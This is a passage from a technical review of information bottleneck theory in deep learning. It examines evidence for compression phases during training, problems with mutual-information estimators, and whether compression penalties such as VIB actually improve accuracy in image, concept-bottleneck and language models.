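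The plots show a short fitting phase, in which I(X;Z) and I(Z;Y) both rise. A much longer compression phase follows, in which I(X;Z) falls while the layers keep their label information. *A Critical Review of Information Bottleneck Theory and its Applications* (2021) reports that with less training data, the compression phase was much shorter and the networks lost important information during it.

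Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby attributed the compression to the randomness of stochastic gradient descent, which computes each update from a small random batch of examples. Early in training, the average gradient is large compared with its variation between batches, and the weights move steadily towards lower error. Once the error is low, the variation exceeds the average, and the weights wander at random among settings that fit the data about equally well. They argued that this makes the weights as random as they can be while keeping training error low, and that layers with such weights keep as little information about the input as a low error allows.

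### How bins turn saturation into compression

In exact arithmetic, tanh never gives the same output for two different sums, so for almost any weights a layer of tanh units keeps all 4,096 inputs distinct. I(X;Z) is therefore 12 bits in every layer throughout training. (It would be infinite with continuous inputs, as explained earlier.) The fall in I(X;Z) shown in the plots must then come from the bins.

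Saxe, Bansal and colleagues explain the effect with a single unit in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* (2019, updated from a 2018 conference paper). A smaller version of their example has eight equally likely inputs: −4, −3, −2, −1, 1, 2, 3 and 4. The unit multiplies its input by a weight w and applies tanh, and its output falls into one of five bins of width 0.4 covering the range from −1 to 1. The last column of the table is for a unit that uses ReLU, the most common choice in practice, which replaces negative values with 0 and leaves positive ones unchanged. Its bins have the same width but start at 0 and continue upwards as far as necessary.

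| Weight w | tanh outputs for inputs 1, 2, 3, 4 | Binned information, tanh | Binned information, ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20 | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| 0.25 | 0.24, 0.46, 0.64, 0.76 | 2 bits | 1.3 bits |
| 2 | 0.96, 0.999, 1.000, 1.000 | 1 bit | 2 bits |

With the smallest weight, every tanh output falls into the middle bin, so the bin carries no information about the input. With w = 0.25, the outputs spread over four bins with two inputs in each. With w = 2, the unit saturates, and all positive inputs land in the top bin and all negative ones in the bottom bin, so the bin gives only the input's sign. But the eight outputs still differ in later decimal places, so the true information is 3 bits for all three weights. The ReLU unit's true information is always 2 bits, because it maps the four negative inputs to 0, and its binned information only rises towards that value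 as the weight grows.

Weights usually start small and grow during training. Saxe and colleagues confirmed that the units in their tanh networks became saturated as the networks learned. Saturation also helps explain why the second phase is slow, since a saturated unit passes back very small gradients.

### Compression and generalisation come apart

Saxe and colleagues first reproduced the 2017 result using the original code. They then replaced tanh with ReLU and divided the range of activity into 100 bins. I(X;Z) rose throughout training in every ReLU layer, and the network still generalised well. They found the same contrast between tanh and ReLU in larger networks trained on MNIST, where they estimated information by assuming Gaussian noise instead of binning.

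They also studied linear networks, which have no activation function to saturate. With Gaussian data and an assumed fixed amount of Gaussian noise on the hidden units, they could calculate exactly I(X;Z), the information the hidden units carry about the input. These networks did not compress. Some generalised well, while others overfitted badly because the number of training examples matched the number of input dimensions. I(X;Z) followed a similar course in both cases. Tanh networks trained on only 30% of the data both compressed and overfitted. Networks could therefore generalise well without a late fall in measured information, and such a fall did not guarantee that they would.

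The assumed noise also makes measured information depend on how the weights are scaled. With a standard Gaussian input and noise of standard deviation 1, a single linear unit with weight w carries ½·log₂(1 + w²) bits of information about its input. Doubling a first-layer weight from 1 to 2 and halving the weight that follows it leaves the network's function unchanged, but raises the information in the hidden unit from 0.5 to 1.16 bits. Saxe and colleagues describe a family of such networks that generalise identically but differ in measured information.

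To test the diffusion explanation, they trained networks with full-batch gradient descent, which has no randomness because it computes every update from the whole training set. The tanh networks compressed about as much as before. The gradients also changed from drift to diffusion in networks that did not compress. They also objected on theoretical grounds that randomness in the weights describes how separate training runs differ, which does not determine how much one trained network retains about its input.

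One of their experiments partly supports the original idea. They gave a linear network 30 inputs that mattered for the task and 70 that were pure noise. Information about the noise inputs rose at first and then fell while information about the useful ones was still growing, so the network learned to ignore the noise without a separate compression phase. Because information about the whole input did not fall, a plot of I(X;Z) would not have shown this change. For an auxiliary loss, this is a reason to measure superfluous information directly, as the first of the four predictions requires.

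Gabrié and colleagues similarly found in 2019 that even ReLU networks can compress if the task contains both relevant and irrelevant information, according to *Layer-Wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi, 2026). *Information Plane Analysis Visualization in Deep Learning via Transfer Entropy* (Moldovan, Caţaron and Andonie, 2024) reports that Gabrié and colleagues found no connection between the information bottleneck and generalisation.

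### Better estimators, mixed results

The original authors replied that Saxe and colleagues had estimated mutual information incorrectly. But Saxe and colleagues had used three kinds of estimator, based on bins, Gaussian noise and distances between neighbouring points, and the results agreed. They also argued that a more accurate estimator would not settle whether networks compress their inputs. They had calculated the information exactly in the linear networks, and the answer still depended on a noise level they had to choose.

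*Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (2019), by Chelombiev and colleagues, gives the reply some support. Their estimators adjust to the range of activity in a network, which helps with activation functions such as ReLU that have no upper limit. Some ReLU networks compressed and others did not, depending on their starting weights. In some runs compression came before any fitting, and the average over 50 runs had no distinct phases. Networks with three other activation functions that have no upper limit also compressed, though less than tanh networks.

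Studies of convolutional networks, a standard design for images, disagree as well. *Information Bottleneck Theory on Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) reports no compression phase in any layer, even with tanh. Spiridonov and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Wickstrøm and colleagues that found both phases in VGG16, a 16-layer network, trained on CIFAR-10. In one layer, however, the estimates violated the data processing inequality, which true mutual information always satisfies, so at least some of them were wrong.

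Large amounts of information are hard to measure with any estimator. If each of N examples falls into its own combination of bins, a binned estimate of I(X;Z) is log₂ N, whatever the true value. The noise-based estimator that Saxe and colleagues used also cannot exceed log₂ N, which is 12.3 bits for 5,000 examples. A layer of ten units with 30 bins each has about 6 × 10¹⁴ possible combinations of bins, so 5,000 examples will rarely share one unless their representations lie very close together.

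More sophisticated estimators cannot remove this limit without extra assumptions. Suppose Z is a copy of an input that takes one of 2⁴⁰ equally likely, unrelated values. A sample of 60,000 inputs has only about a 0.2% chance of containing the same value twice, and with 2¹⁰⁰ possible values the chance is even smaller. Both samples would almost certainly contain no repeats, although Z carries 40 bits in the first case and 100 in the second. To tell the two cases apart, an estimator has to assume something about the data, for example that all the variables are Gaussian, and its accuracy then depends on how well that assumption holds.

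Geiger reviewed the information-plane studies in 2022. Spiridonov and colleagues cite his review as showing that the choice of estimator profoundly affects the results. Moldovan and colleagues cite it as showing that compression on the plane doesn't necessarily mean that a network has learned a minimal sufficient representation, and may not be essential for generalisation. Shwartz-Ziv and Yann LeCun also call the results on compression inconsistent in their 2023 review, *To Compress or Not to Compress*. There is no longer good evidence that two phases are a general law of training.

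### Networks whose information is finite

Two groups avoided the measurement problem by changing the network instead of the estimator. *Information Bottleneck* (2021), by Lorenzen and colleagues, uses quantised networks, whose units can each output only a limited set of values (256 if a unit stores its output in 8 bits). On a given dataset, I(X;Z) is then finite, and one can compute it exactly by counting how many inputs produce each output. All layers had a fitting phase. The output layer compressed in every experiment, while compression in the hidden layers depended on the activation function.

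Lorenzen and colleagues conclude that the early results were not artefacts of binning, and that some networks do not compress, as the critics had said. Both conclusions fit the example of the single unit. If a tanh unit can actually output only five values, a saturated unit passes on only the sign of its input, and the next layer cannot recover the rest. In a network with full precision, later layers can still use the small differences between saturated outputs. The result for the output layer is less surprising, because a network that classifies confidently must give nearly the same output for every input of a class.

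The other approach adds noise to the network. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy describe a 2019 study in which Goldfeld and colleagues developed an estimator for networks with Gaussian noise on every unit and found that I(X;Z) fell during training.

They explain the fall by comparing a layer to a noisy communication channel. The input selects a point, noise shifts it, and a receiver has to work out which point it was. If a layer places two equally likely images ten noise standard deviations apart, a receiver can nearly always distinguish them, and Z carries 1 bit about which image it was. At two standard deviations, Z carries about half a bit. Training pulls images of the same class together, so the noise blurs them and I(X;Z) falls.

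In a noise-free network the mutual information cannot fall in this way, but Goldfeld and colleagues found that the network's representations of images from the same class still move closer together. As they do, more of them share a bin, so the binned estimates had been measuring this clustering. *To Compress or Not to Compress* cites a 2021 study that also found the decrease in mutual information to be essentially equivalent to geometric compression.

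Clustering best explains the 2017 plots because it accounts for both the real change during training and the disagreement between studies about that change. Fixed-width bins measure clustering poorly. If every output of a ReLU layer becomes ten times larger, the clusters are as well separated as before relative to their size, but each one covers more bins, so the mutual information estimate rises. This supports Amjad and Geiger's advice to design penalties that directly encourage clustering.

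### Networks that lose nothing

Some networks keep all the information about their input by design. One way to build such a network is to divide the values in a layer into two halves, a and b, and compute

a′ = a + f(b), b′ = b,

where f can be any small network. Anyone who has the result can recover the original values, since b is unchanged and a = a′ − f(b). If the next layer swaps the roles of the two halves, every value eventually changes, and one can still undo each step. The function f itself does not have to be invertible.

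*A Critical Review of Information Bottleneck Theory and its Applications* notes that such architectures do not compress in the information-theoretic sense. They can still classify images well, so a network can generalise without discarding input information in its hidden layers. It only has to discard information at the end, when it chooses a class.

This is evidence against the claim that compression is necessary, if compression means a fall in the exact I(X;Z). Clustering may still be necessary, because an invertible network can move images of one class so close together that a little noise or rounding would make them indistinguishable.

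### Redefining compression through synergy

Westphal and colleagues propose to keep the idea of a compression phase and change the quantity. They replace I(X;Z) with a complexity term based on how much the separate parts of the input reveal about the network's output. Leaving out the trade-off weight, the term is

(1/2N)·Σ [I(X₋ᵢ;Q) + I(Xᵢ;Q)],

where N is the number of input features, Xᵢ is one feature, X₋ᵢ is all the others, and Q is the network's prediction, reweighted to emphasise correct answers. If the network gets every training label right, Q is simply the prediction.

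The complexity term can fall without compression, because the output can come to depend on features in combination (synergy) with no information lost. In the three-bit example, if the output copies the first bit, then for each i either bit i alone or the other two bits together determine it, and the term equals 0.5. If the output instead indicates whether the number of ones is odd, any one or two of the bits reveal nothing about it, so the term is 0. Both outputs carry exactly 1 bit about the input.

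Westphal and colleagues tested tanh, ReLU and three other activation functions in the kind of experiment Saxe and colleagues had run. The ordinary binned estimate fell only with tanh, but the new term fell with all five. It also fell in networks that learned simple arithmetic functions and in residual networks with 20 to 110 layers trained on CIFAR-10.

Two other estimators gave less consistent results than binning. With a kernel density estimator, the new quantity still fell for all five activation functions and for the arithmetic tasks. With an estimator based on a Gaussian transformation, both the old and new quantities often fell in the activation-function experiment, but the new one frequently rose again later. For the residual networks, neither estimator gave interpretable results for either quantity.

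The binned result for residual networks also has a weakness. Westphal and colleagues reduced each image to 50 features, divided each feature into 30 bins and used 5,000 images. Estimating I(X₋ᵢ;Q) involves 49 features, so almost every image probably has a unique combination of bins. The estimate is then close to the entropy of Q regardless of how the network uses its input, and a fall in it may reflect little more than a change in the distribution of predictions.

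Even with perfect estimates, the new term would not support the original claim, because Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby described what hidden layers retain about the input, and the new term involves only inputs and final predictions. Westphal and colleagues prove that if training accuracy is perfect and both objectives are written as quantities to maximise, theirs is never lower than the original. But their objective can be high while the original is low, so a high score on it doesn't imply that any layer has compressed its input.

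Synergy may still be useful for explaining generalisation. In residual networks of eight depths, Westphal and colleagues estimated how much predictions depended on the combination of an image and the random cropping and flipping applied to it. Networks with more of this dependence tended to have a smaller generalisation gap (correlation −0.79). This is evidence for a different hypothesis and does not support a penalty on I(X;Z).

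Moldovan and colleagues also used a different quantity, transfer entropy, which is how much the recent activity of one layer helps to predict the next activity of another, beyond what the second layer's own past activity predicts. It dropped quickly early in training and then varied little, which they interpreted as fitting followed by compression. But transfer entropy compares adjacent layers over time and does not measure how much either retains about the input.

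### How much of its input can one recover from a layer?

Spiridonov and colleagues avoided estimating mutual information in large networks and instead measured how well a decoder could reconstruct a layer's input from its output. The input is what the layer receives, not the original image. They tested nine convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. A convolutional layer processes small patches one at a time, so they sampled one patch from each of 40,000 images, fitted a linear decoder, and tested it on patches from 8,000 other images.

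Their measure, recoverability, is the share of the variance in the patches that the decoder reconstructs. A value of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means that the decoder does no better than always guessing the average patch. In seven of the nine networks, recoverability fell from about 1.0 in the first layer whose filters cover more than one position to between 0.1 and 0.4 in the last such layer. In MobileNetV2 it fell only to 0.66, and in EfficientNet-B0 it rose from 0.49 to 0.79 at the last such layer.

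The most consistent predictor of a layer's recoverability is how much its architecture forces it to compress, even though the pattern resembles the gradual compression that Tishby and Zaslavsky described. Spiridonov and colleagues calculate this effective compression by dividing the number of directions that account for 98% of the variance in the patches by the number of output channels. If the patches vary in 256 directions and the layer has 128 channels, the value is 2, and a linear decoder cannot recover the patches fully. Layers with a value below 1 had nearly perfect recoverability at any depth.

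For example, four layers of ResNet50 have the same patch size and number of channels, but their inputs vary in different numbers of directions.

| Layer in the block sequence | Effective compression | Recoverability |
|---|---|---|
| First | 6.9 | 0.52 |
| Second | 3.5 | 0.85 |
| Third | 6.8 | 0.52 |
| Fourth | 7.6 | 0.38 |

To separate the effects of training from those of architecture, they gave one layer at a time random weights while keeping its inputs from the trained network the same. If training made layers discard their input, reconstruction should be much worse with the trained weights than with the random ones. It was worse on average in 10 of 13 networks (the original nine and four trained on CIFAR datasets), but mostly by a small margin. The difference ranged from −0.103 in AlexNet to +0.039 in a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10, where the trained weights preserved more.

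The small averages combine opposing effects. Spiridonov and colleagues copied properties of the trained weights into a random layer one at a time. Copying the trained directions (singular vectors) raised recoverability in 11 of 13 networks. Copying the trained distribution of strengths among those directions lowered it in all 13, as did matching how often the trained units are active. In ResNet50, the trained directions raised recoverability by 0.035, the other two properties lowered it by 0.021 and 0.022, and the net difference was only −0.003. Training thus appears to change which parts of its input a layer keeps more than it changes how much the layer keeps.

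Recoverability and mutual information can rank layers differently. If a patch has one direction with a variance of 99 and another with a variance of 1, a layer that keeps only the first has a recoverability of 0.99, even though it loses the other entirely. Mutual information can give a low-variance direction much more weight. To compare the measures, Spiridonov and colleagues treated the patches in four layers of ResNet18 as Gaussian and added noise to the outputs, which allowed an exact calculation. In the three layers after the first, the trained filters carried less mutual information than random ones at every noise level, for example 206 bits compared with 261. But in two of those layers, the trained filters gave the better reconstruction when the noise was low.

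These 206 bits are the closest thing in the study to evidence that training compresses a layer, but the estimate depends on the Gaussian assumption and covers only a few layers of one network. The study also tests only trained networks, so it cannot show whether information rose and then fell during training. And because each test starts from the input to one layer, it misses whatever earlier layers removed. In VGG16, for instance, the last layer's recoverability was 0.98 after training on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, and 0.75 after training on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred. Networks with a random last layer had about the same difference, so it came from the inputs to the layer. The CIFAR-10 inputs were probably simpler by the time they reached that layer, and therefore easier to reconstruct.

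### What language models retain

Few studies have measured compression in language models. Westphal and colleagues tracked BERT, an early language model, while it learned to sort news articles into four categories. With ordinary fine-tuning, its path on the information plane varied greatly from run to run. The paths became more regular when they first trained it on random labels to erase its starting tendencies. In those runs, both the ordinary and the synergy-based quantities fell slowly after a fast fitting step when measured with the kernel density estimator, but neither was interpretable with the Gaussian-based estimator. They measured the ordinary quantity only at the model's four output scores, where compression is least surprising.

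Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026), in *What do your logits know?*, also examined the hidden layers. They showed three vision-language models a picture and asked for a one-word answer on whether it contained a particular object, such as a blue sphere. The ideal bottleneck for this task keeps 1 bit, enough for "yes" or "no". The researchers then trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read other facts about the picture from the model's internal values as it answered.

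They also probed the model's logits, the scores it gives to each possible next token. For Qwen3-VL-8B and computer-generated pictures of simple objects, the table gives the accuracy for the object in question, averaged over the possible answers.

| What the probe reads | Colour (8 options) | Shape (3 options) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (chance) | 12% | 33% |
| Best hidden layer | 85% | 100% |
| Top 2 logits | 14% | 37% |
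| Logits for all spellings of yes and no | 36% | 54% |
| Top 70 or so logits | 85% | 98% |

The question always named the shape and sometimes the colour, so some of a probe's accuracy could come from the question. But probes could also recover properties from the logits that the question did not mention, with somewhat lower accuracy. In ordinary photographs, a probe on the best hidden layer was 94% accurate at detecting whether a person was present, even though the question concerned something else. A probe on the top two logits did no better than chance (50%), while one on several hundred logits reached 92%.

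The hidden layers of these models are thus far from a minimal representation of the answer. Most of the reduction happens at the very end of the network, and its size depends on how many logits one counts. Some commercial services reveal the top 20 logits, so Fedzechkina and colleagues also tested probes given only those. Accuracy fell, but the probes could still detect many properties nobody had asked about, which makes the leftover information a privacy risk.

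One reason may be that transformers add each layer's result to a running total, the residual stream, instead of replacing what was there. Fedzechkina and colleagues note that such residual connections tend to inhibit compression. A probe detects information whether or not the model uses it, so the experiment doesn't show whether the extra information affects the answers. It also doesn't show whether the models held even more of it earlier in training.

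If a model only has to answer a single yes-or-no question, a penalty can remove plenty of superfluous information. But Fedzechkina and colleagues point out that a general-purpose model has to support questions its developers don't know in advance. A person in the background is irrelevant to a question about a bicycle, but becomes relevant if the user next asks who is riding it.

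## Do compression penalties improve accuracy, and is compression the reason?

Trained models often keep plenty of information that their current task doesn't need, so a compression penalty has something to remove. Training the same network with and without the penalty and comparing errors on new data can show whether the penalty raises accuracy. Showing that the fall in I(X;Z) causes the improvement is harder, because a method such as VIB also adds noise to the representation, keeps its values small, and sometimes adds layers to the network. Any of these could raise accuracy on its own.

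### Four controls

Four comparisons would help to isolate the effect of compression:

- The same noise without the penalty. If accuracy rises just as much, the penalty isn't needed to explain the gain. The experimenter has to fix the noise level, because VIB learns its own and shrinks it almost to zero when β is close to zero.
- The same penalty without the noise. Without noise, a network can often satisfy the penalty by making its values smaller, which discards no information. A gain in this case points to some other cause.
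- Well-tuned dropout and weight decay. Dropout randomly switches units off during training, and weight decay penalises large weights. Both are cheap and familiar, so a new penalty should beat them when each has its best settings.
- A sweep of β with measured information. Accuracy at each β shows which setting works best. Testing the first two predictions also requires knowing how much superfluous information and label information the network kept at each setting.

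### VIB on handwritten digits

Alemi and colleagues trained a small fully connected network on MNIST and compared VIB with other ways of reducing overfitting. They also listed results reported by Pereyra and colleagues in 2017. The table gives the share of test images that each network misclassified.

| Method | Runs by Alemi and colleagues | Runs by Pereyra and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| No regularisation | 1.38% | – |
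| Dropout | 1.34% | 1.40% |
| Confidence penalty | 1.36% | 1.17% |
| Label smoothing | 1.40% | 1.23% |
| VIB, β = 0.001 | 1.13% | – |

VIB had the lowest error on the 10,000 MNIST test images, with 25 fewer mistakes than the unregularised network and 4 fewer than the best confidence-penalty result. A count of about 120 errors would vary by around 11 between test sets by chance, so a difference of 4 is no evidence that VIB is better than the confidence penalty.

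The two confidence-penalty results show why tuning matters. They differ by 19 images, a gap nearly as large as VIB's advantage over no regularisation. Alemi and colleagues attribute the gap to slightly different training settings, and they write that it would take much more experimentation to show that VIB is the best regulariser.

Kirsch and colleagues later tried to repeat the experiment with the same architecture and optimisation strategy, but could not reproduce the 1.13% error in five trials per setting. One of their own simpler penalties, combined with dropout, reached it. On harder image datasets, Sefidgaran and colleagues found that VIB improved accuracy by 0.3 to 1.4 percentage points over no penalty, and that using a reference distribution fitted to the data improved it more. VIB can therefore improve accuracy, but the gains are usually small.

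Alemi and colleagues also varied β and plotted the error and the upper bound on I(X;Z). The error rose sharply once β exceeded about 0.01, where the representation held less than the 3.3 bits needed to tell ten classes apart. At very small β, the network overfitted. Both observations fit the second prediction, that accuracy should improve as superfluous information is removed and get worse once information about the label is removed too.

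But noise could explain these results equally well. Alemi and colleagues attributed the overfitting at small β to the noise disappearing. Changing β in VIB changes the noise and the information together. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models by Adaptively Constraining Information Flow* (2025), which applies VIB to models that describe pictures, also treats compression as injecting noise, with more noise meaning less information.

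Averaging over noise looks less likely to be responsible for the improvement. A noisy network can make several predictions for the same image and average them, which often improves accuracy. Alemi and colleagues found that averaging over 12 draws helped at intermediate values of β, but that the extra benefit had roughly disappeared at the values where VIB performed best.

### Training one layer at a time

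Tishby and Zaslavsky had argued that every layer of a good network should score well on the IB objective. Elad, Haviv and colleagues (2019), in *Direct Validation of the Information Bottleneck Principle for Deep Nets*, tested this by training each layer on such an objective, freezing it, and moving on to the next. They used no classification loss until the end, when they fitted one linear layer to turn the result into class scores. For each layer, they minimised

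−I(Z;Y) + β·I(X;Z + ε),

where ε is Gaussian noise. The noise is only part of the measurement, so the network itself stays noise-free. To estimate the two information terms, they trained auxiliary networks to tell matching pairs, such as an image and its own representation, from mismatched ones. The better a network can do this, the more information the pair shares.

The table compares test accuracy with that of a network whose layers all trained together on cross-entropy, known as end-to-end training.

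| Training data | Cross-entropy, end to end | Layer by layer, label term only | Layer by layer, both terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of MNIST | 85.78% | 85.12% | 86.57% |
| All of MNIST | 97.73% | 97.77% | 98.09% |
| CIFAR-10 | 58.23% | 60.59% | 61.75% |

Layers trained separately on an IB-style objective can classify as well as an ordinary network, and adding the compression term improved accuracy by 0.3 to 1.5 points. This directly supports the idea that the objective describes useful layers. However, the label term and layer-by-layer training produced about two thirds of the advantage over cross-entropy on CIFAR-10 without the compression term.

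The experiment also doesn't show that compression caused the rest. As Elad and colleagues acknowledge, I(X;Z) is infinite in a noise-free network with continuous inputs, and their penalty doesn't change that. As in the linear networks of Saxe and colleagues, shrinking one layer's weights lowers the measured information, but the next layer can recover everything by enlarging its weights.

Elad and colleagues interpret the penalty as a form of weight decay that takes the statistics of the input into account. Their results therefore need a comparison with ordinary weight decay, which the published table doesn't include. But the penalty did more than shrink the values, because when they made β large, the first layer's representations also collected into compact groups. This looks like the clustering that explained the apparent compression of ordinary networks, and it could help a classifier even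 if the exact I(X;Z) never fell.

The networks were also weak by the standards of the time. They reached 62% accuracy on CIFAR-10, while Kirsch and colleagues reached 94% a year later with a standard residual network. Regularisation that helps a weak network may add little to a strong one.

Elad and colleagues called their results strong and direct evidence for the IB theory of deep learning. Yu and colleagues wrote more cautiously that they partially corroborate it. It is also unclear how much less the cross-entropy network compressed. *End-to-End Training Induces Information Bottleneck through Layer-Role Differentiation* (2024) argues that end-to-end training itself produces a bottleneck. If so, Elad and colleagues may have compared two kinds of compression.

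### Simple penalties and injected noise

The work of Kirsch and colleagues bears most directly on the role of noise. They wanted an IB loss simple enough for standard image networks, so they looked for quantities that are easy to compute and never smaller than the superfluous information. For a continuous representation,

I(X;Z|Y) = H(Z|Y) − H(Z|X).

The entropies on the right can be negative, because the entropy of a continuous variable depends on its scale. Kirsch and colleagues fix this by adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of about 0.24, which has an entropy of exactly zero. H(Z|X) then can't be negative, and it follows that

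I(X;Z|Y) ≤ H(Z|Y) ≤ H(Z).

A Gaussian has the highest entropy of any distribution with a given variance, so penalising the variance limits the entropy. This leads to three alternative penalties, each added to cross-entropy with a weight γ:

- the logarithm of each unit's variance within a class, which limits H(Z|Y);
- the logarithm of each unit's variance over all classes, which limits H(Z);
- the average squared size of Z, which also limits H(Z), but more loosely.

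With an otherwise deterministic encoder, the squared-size penalty is equivalent to VIB with the noise level held fixed. It takes hardly any extra code.

They trained residual networks on CIFAR-10 and on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet with larger pictures, and estimated I(X;Z) from distances between neighbouring representations. All three penalties lowered it, and networks with stronger penalties lost more label information, as the IB trade-off implies. These networks also overfitted less, in that their loss on test images rose less after its lowest point. But dropout had a similar effect, and more dropout reduced overfitting further. In a comparison on CIFAR-10, accuracy on ordinary test images was about the same with or without the squared-size penalty.

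The within-class penalty performed worst, even though it most closely matches the superfluous information that the principle requires removing. Kirsch and colleagues suspected that their batches were too small, since a batch of 128 images has only about 13 per class from which to estimate a variance. Doubling the batch size helped. This estimation problem doesn't count against the principle, but it does mean that a loss that follows the principle more closely can be less useful.

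When they removed the injected noise, the squared-size penalty had only a very weak effect, with or without dropout. A separate experiment on MNIST shows why. After each round of training, they shrank the representation and enlarged the decoder's weights so that the network still computed the same function. Without noise, the entropy of Z could keep falling with no change in the error rate, until the numbers became too small for the computer to store accurately. The error did rise as the entropy approached zero when noise was present.

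Suppose a single unit's values are Gaussian and the injected noise has a standard deviation of 0.24.

| Standard deviation of the unit's values | Squared size, relative to the first row | Information, no noise | Information, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | infinite | 2.1 bits |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | infinite | 0.11 bits |
| 10 | 100 | infinite | 5.4 bits |

The penalty limits information only if there is noise. Without noise, moving from the first row to the second cuts the penalty a hundredfold but loses no information, because the decoder can scale the values back up. If there is noise, the decoder scales that up too, so it can't recover the lost information.

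The last row shows a corresponding problem with using noise alone. If nothing penalises large values, the network can make them so large that the noise hardly matters. If an experiment adds noise without a penalty and finds no benefit, the noise may therefore have had little effect on the network.

The ablation confirms that the penalty and the noise work together, as the compression explanation requires. It doesn't rule out the possibility that the noise improves accuracy and the penalty only keeps the network from making the noise small relative to the signal. Relatively large noise forces the decoder to give the same answer for slightly different representations, which could reduce overfitting by itself.

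*Explainable Multimodal Regression via Information Decomposition* (2025) reports that injected noise plays a significant role in its results on MOSI and MOSEI, two collections of video clips labelled for sentiment. But the noise also makes the representations more nearly Gaussian, which the rest of the method requires. If accuracy drops when the noise is removed, the cause could be the violated Gaussian assumption and have little to do with compression.

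### Concept bottlenecks

A newer test comes from concept bottleneck models, which first predict concepts that people can understand, such as the colour of a bird's wing, and then use them to predict the class. The concept values often carry extra information about the picture, a problem called leakage. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, published in February 2026, adds a penalty on the information that the concepts hold about the input. The researchers applied two versions of the penalty to several kinds of concept model, on datasets of bird species (CUB), mammals (AwA2) and everyday objects (aPY).

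| Dataset | Change in accuracy across all models, in points | One model without the penalty | The same model at β from 0.1 to 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | +0.4 to +4.7 | 70.8% | 72.2–72.9% |
| AwA2 | −1.3 to +0.3 | 87.6% | 87.9–88.6% |
| aPY | −0.2 to +6.3 | 79.7% | 85.0–85.8% |

The penalty improved accuracy for every model on CUB and for most on aPY, but made little consistent difference on AwA2. Training time mattered more than the penalty. On CUB, training the model in the third column for 1,000 rounds instead of 100 improved its accuracy by 8.7 points, and the penalty then added 1.1 to 1.5 points.

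The last column is harder to explain by compression. On aPY, the model gained more than 5 points at β = 0.1, but increasing β ninefold changed almost nothing. The researchers call the sweep inconclusive. Its small variations are no larger than the differences between repeated experiments. For example, at β = 0.5, one version scored 87.4% on AwA2 in the main comparison and 88.3% in the sweep.

One would expect a flat line if the gain came from something all the penalised models share. They all have two extra output layers, one for the mean and one for the standard deviation of each concept value, and draw the concepts at random from the resulting distribution. The plain model has neither the extra layers nor the noise. Running the modified network at β = 0 would have shown how much of the gain comes from these changes, but the sweep starts at 0.1.

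One version of the penalty is close to a direct reward for noise. Its loss is

L = L_label + (1 − β)·[L_concepts − H(C)],

where L_label and L_concepts are cross-entropies, and the researchers calculate H(C) from the standard deviations of the noise. Lowering this loss therefore encourages more noise. Since the factor is 1 − β, a larger β weakens the encouragement, so in this version β doesn't control compression in the usual way.

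This version also failed at first. When the entropy term could influence the whole network, accuracy on CUB was 60.8%, ten points lower than with no penalty. Accuracy rose to 72.6% after the researchers stopped the term's gradient from reaching the image encoder, so in the successful version the compression term does not directly influence which features the encoder extracts from a picture.

The researchers also estimated mutual information, which few studies of accuracy do. In one kind of model, IntCEM, the penalty lowered the information about the input in both the concepts and the layer before them, while the concepts kept their information about the label. That agrees with the first prediction. But the penalised versions of the model in the table held more information about the input than the plain version, even though they were more accurate.

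Their explanation is that the plain model compresses too much and loses useful features, while the penalised one keeps what matters and drops the rest. This could be true, because superfluous information is I(X;C) − I(C;Y), which would have fallen if the penalty raised I(C;Y) by more than I(X;C). Two leakage scores, based on how well the concept values predict concepts they shouldn't reveal, did fall substantially. But if I(X;C) rose, the model gained accuracy by keeping more of the input, and the compression penalty must have helped indirectly, perhaps by making training more stable.

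### Language models

Studies of language models have mostly tested whether a complete method works, which makes it hard to credit any one part. In *Breaking Memorization Barriers in LLM Code Fine-Tuning via Information Bottleneck*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) added an IB penalty when fine-tuning models on programming examples. In one experiment, they trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write Verilog, a language for describing electronic circuits. With the penalty, the model solved more problems on its first attempt than after conventional fine-tuning and produced correct programs more consistently over repeated attempts.

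Wang and colleagues argue that the original model had already memorised many of the training examples, which kept it from learning anything general from them. To test this, they left out the penalty and instead removed the 10% of examples the model had memorised most strongly. First-attempt accuracy again improved substantially.

This supports their account of memorisation, but it also suggests that the penalty may work by changing which examples most influence training, rather than by compression. Wang and colleagues partly describe it this way, comparing its effect to restarting an optimisation from a random point to escape a poor solution. The two remedies would support the third prediction only if they also removed similar amounts of superfluous information.

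Reinforcement learning gives even less reason to credit compression. Lei and colleagues' method, which rewards randomness at useful steps of a model's reasoning, improved accuracy in mathematics. But their original IB term includes the entropy of each token given the correct answer, and computing this would require generating extra responses, when generation already takes up more than half of the training time. They therefore replaced the term for each token with its ordinary entropy, Hₜ, multiplied by its advantage, after noting that the original term must lie between −Hₜ and Hₜ.

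That range allows the term to be either positive or negative. Its sign depends on the advantage, a standard quantity in reinforcement learning that doesn't come from the information bottleneck. The final change to the training program is a single line and doesn't estimate I(X;Z). The plain entropy bonus, which follows more directly from their compression argument, had lowered accuracy.

Other researchers have concluded that compression alone is not enough. In *Mitigating Translationese Bias in Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge via Disentangled Information Bottleneck*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained language models to judge text quality without favouring machine translations. They used VIB's penalty but warned that a compressed representation may keep a simple misleading cue and discard a more complicated reliable one. Their loss therefore also trains a second representation to capture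 the misleading cues, and penalises any overlap between the two. The complete method outperformed ordinary fine-tuning, but that comparison does not isolate the effect of compression.

### Does more compression help more?

In several recent sweeps, performance peaks at an intermediate compression strength, as the second prediction suggests. *IBNorm* (2025) builds compression into the layers that rescale a network's internal values, and got its best results with the middle of three strengths (0.5, 4 and 8). *VIB-AVSR* (2026) places VIB modules inside an audio-visual speech recogniser based on a language model. Setting β to 1 sharply raised the average word error rate to 17.68%, whereas a single module with much weaker compression achieved 15.03%. Adding a third module made recognition worse even for clear speech.

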